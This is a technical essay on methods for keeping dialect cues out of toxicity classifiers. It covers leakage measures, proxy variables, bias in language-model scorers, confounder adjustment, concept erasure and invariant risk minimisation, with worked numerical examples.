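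The strongest penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so it mostly removed the extra information rather than the concepts. However, it barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Comments also vary in many ways at once, so CIFAR-10 is probably a better guide than the simple scenes to how the penalty would work in a toxicity filter.

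### Measuring leakage

One way to detect leakage is to check whether a score predicts the label better than the true concept does. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. For a true concept $c$, its score $\hat{c}$ and a label $y$, they define concepts-task leakage as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

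where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. Suppose half of the comments are toxic, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If true hostility matches the label 80 percent of the time, with mistakes equally common in both directions, it provides 0.28 bits. If the hostility score matches the label 95 percent of the time, it provides 0.71 bits. The leakage is then about 0.44, and the score must contain something besides hostility.

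This measure can miss leakage if a score gains information about dialect while losing information about hostility. If the two changes cancel out, the result is zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

The researchers estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together. In artificial data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers planted less leakage. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values are hard to interpret.

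Accuracy can't replace these measures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on simple scenes, and both predicted the concepts and the labels with 100 percent accuracy. They then replaced all the concept scores with the correct values. One model did as well as a head trained on the correct values, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower because its head had learned to rely on details of the scores that the correct values don't contain. Across eight test settings, concepts-task leakage correlated with this kind of drop at 0.49 to 0.84.

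Neither measure identifies what has leaked. A developer who suspects dialect could apply the test that Almudévar and colleagues used for omitted attributes. The developer would train one classifier to predict dialect from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. If the second classifier does better on new comments, the scores leak information about dialect.

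### Correct variables that predict dialect

A proxy is a permitted variable that predicts an excluded one. Even a perfect informality score helps predict dialect if one dialect appears mostly in informal comments. Rounding the score doesn't prevent this, and the leakage measures would be zero because the score contains only informality.

Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose 20 percent of comments are in the dialect, and 80 percent of those are informal, compared with 30 percent of the rest. An informal comment then has a 40 percent chance of being in the dialect. If slang and missing punctuation have the same percentages, and the three variables are independent within each group, a comment with all three has an 83 percent chance of being in the dialect. A developer who reviews the variables one at a time could easily overlook their combined effect.

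*Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers that use named concepts. A classifier may learn to recognise a tiger by the jungle around it, even if it detects jungle correctly. The paper's solution is to let only descriptions of the tiger itself, such as its colour or shape, count towards the label "tiger". The equivalent in a toxicity filter would be to let hostility and threat, but not informality, count towards "toxic".

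Removing every variable that predicts dialect would also remove some that the filter needs. If researchers collect toxic comments by searching for insults from one dialect, hostility will predict dialect in their data, but the filter still needs hostility because that is what the label should record. Researchers can drop informality, but swearing is a harder case, because "his ass" is an insult in some comments and means "him" in others.

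### When the scorer reacts to dialect

Dialect can also affect the measurement of a variable that has nothing to do with it. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models pairs of texts with the same content in standard and African-American English. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about each text. This is how the average share of "yes" answers changed in the dialect version:

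| Question | Change, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 |

The questions about anger and toxicity used only 20 pairs of messages, and the others used only 15 pairs of introductions. The change for anger was statistically significant in 9 of the 19 models. The exact sizes of the changes are therefore uncertain, but their direction was very consistent.

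With these scorers, "professional tone" is close to a dialect detector. If half the texts are in the dialect, guessing "dialect" whenever a model rates the tone unprofessional would be right about 89 percent of the time on average. Guessing the same way from the toxicity question would be right only about 55 percent of the time.

A smaller shift can still change decisions. The retrained filter in the earlier example had a weight of 5 on hostility and a bias of −2, so it gives a comment with a hostility score of 0.3 and no threat a 38 percent probability of being toxic. If the scorer adds 0.15 because the comment is in the dialect, the probability rises to 56 percent and the filter flags it. Deleting informality from the list doesn't prevent this. A scorer can also be less accurate in the dialect, as Mire and colleagues found for reward models, and subtracting a fixed amount from every score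 wouldn't restore the lost accuracy.

Testing the scorer with names instead of dialect could be misleading. When Törnberg swapped names in short biographies, names associated with Black people raised the share of "aggressive" ratings by only 1.2 percentage points. These names raised hireability by 3.1 points, whereas the dialect lowered it by 30.5 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check.

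Human raters don't necessarily solve the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A scorer trained on such ratings could learn the same pattern.

Shared bias also makes leakage harder to detect, because leakage measures use people's concept labels as the ground truth. If annotators and the scorer overrate hostility in the dialect to the same degree, the score will appear to measure only hostility. Törnberg similarly warns that comparing a model's ratings with a small set of human ones is unlikely to reveal the bias. Scoring both dialect versions of the same comment is a better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's ratings.

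### What a missing variable does

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that simplifying a prediction rule can make group membership useful even when it wasn't before. Suppose a person's outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, where each variable is 0 or 1. In group A, 60 percent of people have $x_2 = 1$, whatever their $x_1$, compared with 30 percent in group D. If a rule uses both variables, group membership adds nothing, because anyone with two ones has an outcome of 2. If the rule leaves out $x_2$, the average outcomes differ by group:

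| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With equal numbers from both groups, predicting 1.45 for everyone with $x_1 = 1$ gives a mean squared error of 0.2475. Using group membership lowers this to 0.225, so minimising error favours using it. Doing so hurts members of D with $x_2 = 1$, whose predicted outcome is 1.3 although their actual outcome is 2. Members of A with $x_2 = 0$ have a predicted outcome of 1.6 although their actual outcome is 1.

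Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider rules that rank applicants, for instance for a job or a loan, and admit them from the top. A simple rule in their sense sorts people into cells by fixing some variables and ignoring others. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average outcome, and at least one cell mixes people with different outcomes. They prove two results:

1. For every simple rule, there is a more complex one that never does worse on either the average outcome of those admitted or the share of them from group D. At some admission rate, it does better on both.
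2. If a rule ignores group membership and mixes people with different outcomes, splitting its cells by group never lowers the average outcome of those admitted and sometimes raises it. It also never raises the share from group D and sometimes lowers it.

To see how the improvement in the first result works, take 100 people with $x_1 = 1$ from each group. The simple rule doesn't distinguish between them, so if it admits 30 at random, their average outcome will be about 1.45 and about half will be from D. A rule that also uses $x_2$ and group membership can first admit the 30 members of D who have $x_2 = 1$, whose average outcome is 2.

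The proofs assume that group membership doesn't affect the outcome once all the variables are known. They also assume that every combination of variables occurs in both groups, and that combinations with higher outcomes have a higher ratio of A members to D members. They exclude ties between the outcomes of different combinations and between the averages of different sets of people. The example breaks these conditions slightly, since people with only $x_1$ and people with only $x_2$ both have an outcome of 1. It would meet them if $x_2$ counted slightly more than $x_1$, members of A had $x_1 = 1$ slightly more often, and tiny random changes to the outcomes removed any remaining ties.

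Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their second result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. After these laws took effect, racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants increased. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record used race to guess it.

A toxicity filter that adds up continuous scores isn't a simple rule in their sense, but leaving out a variable can have the same effect. Suppose swearing is toxic only when aimed at someone, which is true of 60 percent of the swearing comments in the standard language and 30 percent of those in the dialect. If the filter's variables include swearing but not whether it is aimed at someone, dialect helps predict the label. Training can then reduce error by putting weight on proxies for dialect or on dialect information that has leaked into other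 scores.

In this case, using dialect would help its speakers, because their swearing is less often an insult. A classifier that ignored both dialect and whether the swearing is aimed at someone would flag too many of their harmless comments. Adding a variable for whether it is aimed at someone would solve the problem without using dialect.

### The case for some leakage

Developers often can't list every variable that matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model then needs some leakage to be accurate. In one experiment, a model identified bird species using only 22 named concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers passed to its head. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a strict bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost as well as the strict bottleneck did.

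Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers everything about the label that the named concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in a part of the model that a person can correct. To encourage benign leakage, training also penalises the model for predicting the wrong label when all its concept scores are replaced with the correct values. With this penalty, correcting the bird model's concept scores improved its predictions.

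Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' weights. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks trained with different seeds. The models evidently use the named concepts in similar ways. The unnamed numbers still matter, since the model that had them was 26 percentage points more accurate.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The head may have learned to combine a mistaken score with the unnamed numbers, so correcting only the score can produce a combination that the head handles badly.

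In tests on bird classification, Verghese and colleagues corrected 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, 91 percent of these orders included a point where the average error was higher than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, which lowered the figure to 51 percent. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

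Espinosa Zarlenga leaves aside the objection that leakage can encourage shortcuts, because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. But this is the main objection for a developer who wants to exclude dialect. If moderators wrongly flag comments written in a dialect, dialect helps predict the moderators' labels beyond what hostility explains. The first condition for benign leakage then requires the unnamed numbers to include that information about dialect.

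## Can the features stay free and an unwanted dimension still be ruled out?

A developer who only wants to keep dialect out of a toxicity filter can keep the embedding instead of replacing it with a list of named variables. Several methods leave the features free and target the unwanted cue directly. They differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand. Some require labels for the cue, some require only the source of each text, and a few require neither.

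### When the developer can label the cue

In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) use a method from the social sciences to adjust for a confounder, a variable that influences both the text and the label. Suppose that 90 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men in a training set of Twitter users smoke. A classifier that predicts smoking from tweets will treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking, and will do badly on new users if only 10 percent of the women among them smoke.

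The remedy is to give the classifier each user's gender during training, so that it doesn't have to infer gender from the words. For new users the gender is unknown, so the classifier calculates the probability once for each gender and averages the results:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ the label, $z$ the confounder and $p(z)$ its share in the training data. Suppose 30 percent of the training comments are in the dialect, and a toxicity filter gives a comment a 60 percent probability of being toxic if it is in the dialect and 20 percent if it isn't. The adjusted probability is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 percent. The filter uses the weights 0.3 and 0.7 for every comment, even one that is obviously in the dialect. An ordinary filter that detected the dialect would give that comment a probability of nearly 60 percent.

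This works only if the head gets its information about dialect from the added input and not from words such as "iont". Landeiro and Culotta encourage this by making the added input large. Raising the weighted sum by 2 takes a weight of 2 if the input is 1, but only 0.2 if the input is 10. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is a hundredth as large for the smaller weight.

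They tested the method on predicting whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Adjustment pushed the weights of words like "makeup" and "bestie" close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" stayed important. The adjusted classifier was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the link between gender and city differed strongly between training and test data, and at most about 2 points less accurate when the link stayed the same. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), their first paper on the method, adjustment raised accuracy from 60 to 81 percent in one setting.

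Such shifts also happen without a researcher arranging them. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of US Congress members from tweets, with healthcare as a confounding topic. As the link between party and topic changed over time, the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64. The adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher when the shift was largest.

The method depends on accurate labels for the confounder. With correct gender labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 in one test, but the gain shrank as the researchers made more labels wrong. This is a problem for dialect, which developers usually label automatically. The dialect classifier that Spliethöver and colleagues used was right only about 78 percent of the time.

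Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) uses the labels to divide the texts into groups, such as friendly comments in the dialect. It then minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts. In the earlier set of 1,000 comments, a filter that detects only dialect gets two of the four groups entirely wrong, so Group DRO would push training away from such a filter.

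Last-layer retraining is simpler. The developer keeps the embedding model and fits a new head on equal numbers of comments from each group. The smallest groups in the example have 30 comments, which gives a balanced set of 120. In that set, dialect alone predicts the label only half of the time. For a linear head on a frozen embedding, this is ordinary logistic regression on balanced data. However, 120 comments are few for a head with hundreds of weights, which can fit any labels assigned to them.

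None of these methods can do much if the mismatched groups are empty. In another of Landeiro and Culotta's tests, classifiers had to tell Liberal from Conservative members of the Canadian parliament by their speeches. In the first parliament all the Liberals were in government, so party and government status coincided perfectly. In the later one the roles were reversed. With only five examples from the later parliament, training on a balanced subset was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods, and adjustment overtook it only once there were 58 such examples.

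Wrong labels can also leave a group empty. In the earlier example, moderators wrongly flagged all five friendly comments in the dialect, so no comment in the dialect is labeled "acceptable". The developer then has nothing in that group to reweight and has to correct the labels first.

### Removing the cue from the representation

A developer could also try to remove dialect from the embedding, so that the head has nothing to use. Adversarial training sets two networks against each other. The adversary tries to predict the dialect from the text's representation, while the encoder, which produces the representation, learns to make the adversary fail. The encoder therefore minimises

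$$\text{task loss} - \text{adversary's loss}$$

Tsvetshop's *Demoting Spurious Confounds in Text Classification*, a summary of one lab's research, describes using adversarial training to identify a writer's native language. Ordinary classifiers tended to predict Swedish if a text mentioned Sweden. After training against such topics, the classifier generalised better and relied more on writing style.

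But a failing adversary doesn't prove that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets, or whether a tweet mentioned another user, while hiding a trait of the author. In the test with sentiment and race, the adversary ended with 49.0 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The researchers then trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the finished representations, and it predicted race with 56.0 percent accuracy. The other tests went similarly:

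| Task | Hidden trait | Accuracy for the trait, ordinary training | Accuracy for the trait, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

One likely reason is that the adversary trains while the encoder is still changing, whereas the new classifier trains on a fixed encoder. Larger adversaries and several adversaries at once helped, but none removed the traits completely. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers shouldn't trust this method to hide a trait. Their tests show that the sentiment classifier's representation still encoded race, but not how much the classifier used it.

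Linear erasure uses a formula instead of adversarial training. The method in *LEACE* (2023) changes the embeddings as little as possible while making the average embedding the same for both dialects. After that, no linear classifier can predict dialect better than one that gives every text the same probability, at least on the texts used to fit the formula. The developer needs dialect labels for those texts but not for new ones.

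Equal averages can be the wrong target when dialect and hostility are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasure must then either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute detectable among texts with the same label. A small example shows why. Suppose 80 percent of the comments in the dialect are hostile, compared with 20 percent of the others, and a score is 1 for hostile comments and 0 for friendly ones. Its average is 0.8 in the dialect and 0.2 outside it, so even a perfect hostility score fails the requirement. Subtracting 0.6 from every comment in the dialect would equalise the averages:

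| Comment | Original score | Score with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, standard language | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile, dialect | 1 | 0.4 |
| Friendly, standard language | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly, dialect | 0 | −0.6 |

Among friendly comments and among hostile ones, the new score perfectly distinguishes the dialect from the standard language. Hostile comments in the dialect are also much closer to friendly comments in the standard language, so a noisy filter would confuse the two more often.

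He and colleagues instead equalise the averages separately within each label, which requires texts labelled for both the task and the attribute. They tested this on images, including chest X-rays where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. The method recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure, without making the tube much easier to detect within each diagnosis. The two versions of erasure resemble the two conflicting requirements that Veitch and colleagues derived, so here too a developer needs to know where the correlation came from to choose between them.

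Even successful linear erasure prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*) found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover it after earlier erasure methods, including ones that fine-tune the language model. Their own method erased more of the attribute but reduced performance on the main task.

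Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have since erased an attribute while losing less of the other information. They train an encoder to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from that representation plus the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the representation only needs to contain everything else. On BERT embeddings of short biographies, a classifier then predicted gender correctly about 56 percent of the time, close to chance, and profession 74 percent of the time. With the method by Akbari and colleagues, at a similar level of erasure, accuracy for profession was 56 to 61 percent.

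Simai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their method removes the attribute and keeps everything else. One condition is that the attribute is independent of the rest of the text's content. A correlation between dialect and hostility violates this condition, and that correlation is usually why the developer wants to remove dialect. In a simulation, small violations did only a little harm.

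Complete removal is also the wrong goal for cues that matter to the label. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the text is negative, but it helps if the text is ambiguous. They estimate how much adding a cue changes the label on average, call this effect $\tau$, and penalise the classifier for departing from it:

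$$\big(f(x,1) - f(x,0) - \tau\big)^2$$

Here $f(x,1)$ and $f(x,0)$ are the predictions with and without the cue. In a toxicity filter, $\tau$ might be positive for swearing. For dialect, the developer should set $\tau$ to 0 rather than estimate it, because an estimate from biased labels would reproduce the bias.

### When only the sources are known

Suppose nobody has labelled the dialect, but the comments come from two sites. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a head that is as good as possible on both sites at once, which a head usually isn't if it relies on a cue whose link to the label varies. Let $R_e(\alpha)$ be the average loss on source $e$ after multiplying all the head's weighted sums by $\alpha$. In its practical version, IRM minimises

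$$\sum_e \left[R_e(1) + \lambda\,R_e'(1)^2\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The derivative $R_e'(1)$ is zero if making the head slightly more or less confident wouldn't lower the loss on source $e$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the derivative counts.

Suppose hostility matches the label 80 percent of the time on both sites, while dialect matches it 70 percent of the time on the first site and 90 percent on the second. In the combined data, both cues match the label 80 percent of the time, so ordinary training can't separate them. A head that uses either cue with 80 percent confidence has a total loss of 1.00. But 80 percent is too high for the dialect head on the first site and too low on the second. With $\lambda = 100$, this adds a penalty of 3.8, while the hostility head has no penalty.

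Grunenwald and colleagues used this objective in the tests described earlier, with frozen embeddings from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. IRM gained 7 to 58 percentage points when the shortcut was reversed, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. It worked even when the cue's strength differed only slightly between the sources, and generally worked better when the difference was larger. With no difference, IRM reduces to ordinary training.

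Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a natural social cue, gender. They paired mostly male professions with mostly female ones, such as physician and nurse, and trained heads to tell the two apart using biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99 percent of biographies in one training source, 80 percent in the other, and none in the test set. Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy was 43 percent with ordinary training and 79 percent with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8 to 47 percent, which is still below guessing. The researchers also made a quarter of the labels wrong, which weakened the real signal, so the heads would probably rely less on gender in cleaner data.

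In another test, they inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. When the names were misleading, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57 to 67 percent. On unmodified reviews, it lowered accuracy from 76 to 72 percent.

Earlier results were less encouraging. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the WILDS benchmark (2021) found no consistent advantage for IRM on naturally varying data, including text. Dranker and colleagues (2021) found that IRM helped little with natural language inference when the sources were genres of text, and more when they built sources that differed in a known bias. This fits the theory, since two genres needn't differ in the cue that matters. Theoretical work also suggests that large models can satisfy the penalty without generalising better, a problem that a test with a linear head wouldn't reveal.

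The new study also has an important weakness. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build. In that search, ordinary training did better than IRM in all 12 confounding settings, although the paper's text says IRM was consistently ahead.

IRM's biggest limitation for social cues is that a bias can be stable. If moderators on every site wrongly flag posts in a dialect at the same rate, the link between dialect and label doesn't vary, so IRM doesn't penalise it.

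### When nobody has identified the cue

Some methods guess the groups from a model's mistakes. In Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, a small model first learns the task, and the texts it gets wrong count as the minority. These are likely to be texts where an easy cue points to the wrong label. While the main model trains, the method mixes the representation of each other text with that of a minority text with the same label, which weakens the easy cue. They compared it with the methods for labelled groups on CivilComments:

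| Method | Group labels needed | Average accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Group DRO | yes | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | yes | 83.7% | 69.8% |
| Interpolated learning | no | 84.7% | 73.9% |

Surprisingly, the method without group labels did best. Its advantage would probably disappear if the easy cue matched every training label, because the small model would then make few mistakes to learn from.

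For each cue it has found and confirmed, UNMASK divides the training texts by label and by whether the cue is present. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrain the head on equal numbers from each group. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent and RoBERTa's from 55.7 to 72.1 percent, while BERT's average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 percent with groups labelled by people. The two studies' set-ups may differ, so this is weak evidence that the automatic groups are better, but it suggests they are about as good. Linear erasure of the same cues reached only about 65 percent.

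The test suited UNMASK because the test groups comments by the identities they mention, and code can find identity words. Six of the ten cues contained such words, covering six of the eight identities. A simpler search for the ten words most closely tied to a label returned only insults, and retraining on groups based on those words reached 64.8 percent. UNMASK would probably help less with dialect, since it can't find stylistic cues.

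Retraining only the head lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on natural language inference by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this happened because changing the head alone can't reweight patterns of sentence structure that are spread across the task's three labels. But Korakakis and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points from last-layer retraining on harder inference examples, so the failure may depend on how researchers choose the groups.

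Another method worked better there. It trains BERT together with a simple model given only the suspected cues, so that BERT learns mainly what the cues can't explain. The best version raised accuracy on the word-overlap test from 52 to 65 percent. On CivilComments, the basic version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each identity with UNMASK's cues than with the simple word list, but it also missed more toxic ones.

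### What to exclude or what to include

To use these methods, a developer must know which feature to exclude or have data in which that feature varies. Using named variables, or naming the wanted feature in a prompt, requires knowing what to include instead. In the August 2026 experiments, naming the wanted feature in the prompt hardly affected linear heads.

When the label is broad and the unwanted cue is narrow, it is easier to specify what to exclude than what to include. Toxicity includes threats, insults, mockery and much else, so any list of its features will probably miss something. If the only worry is one dialect, the developer can collect a few hundred friendly comments in that dialect and hostile ones outside it, have people who know the dialect label them, and retrain the head.

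Ruling out unwanted cues while leaving the features free becomes harder as the number of cues grows. With two labels and $k$ yes-or-no cues, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups to balance. Dialect alone gives 4 groups, dialect with gender, age and class gives 32, and ten cues give 2,048, many of which would be nearly empty. A list of wanted variables doesn't grow with the number of unwanted cues. Listing the wanted variables is easier than balancing groups when there is already a short rule, such as a site's rule to remove comments containing threats or private addresses. The developer then needs only two scores and can test each against the rule.

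But the developer still has to check whether those scores change with dialect, and to do that they must first suspect that dialect could be a cue. Using named variables therefore reduces the work of balancing groups more than the work of thinking of possible cues.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by fitting a head with a few named scores on balanced groups. A head with three scores has only four weights to learn from the 120 balanced comments, instead of hundreds. Confounder adjustment works less well with named scores if the scorer is biased. Suppose the scorer adds 0.15 to the hostility score of every comment in the dialect, and hostility has a weight of 5. If the labels are correct, a head that also has dialect as an input in training can learn to subtract 0.75 for it, which cancels the error. Adjustment then averages over both dialects for every new comment, so it subtracts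 the same amount from all of them and the bias returns. In that case, the filter needs a comment's dialect as an input to treat it fairly.
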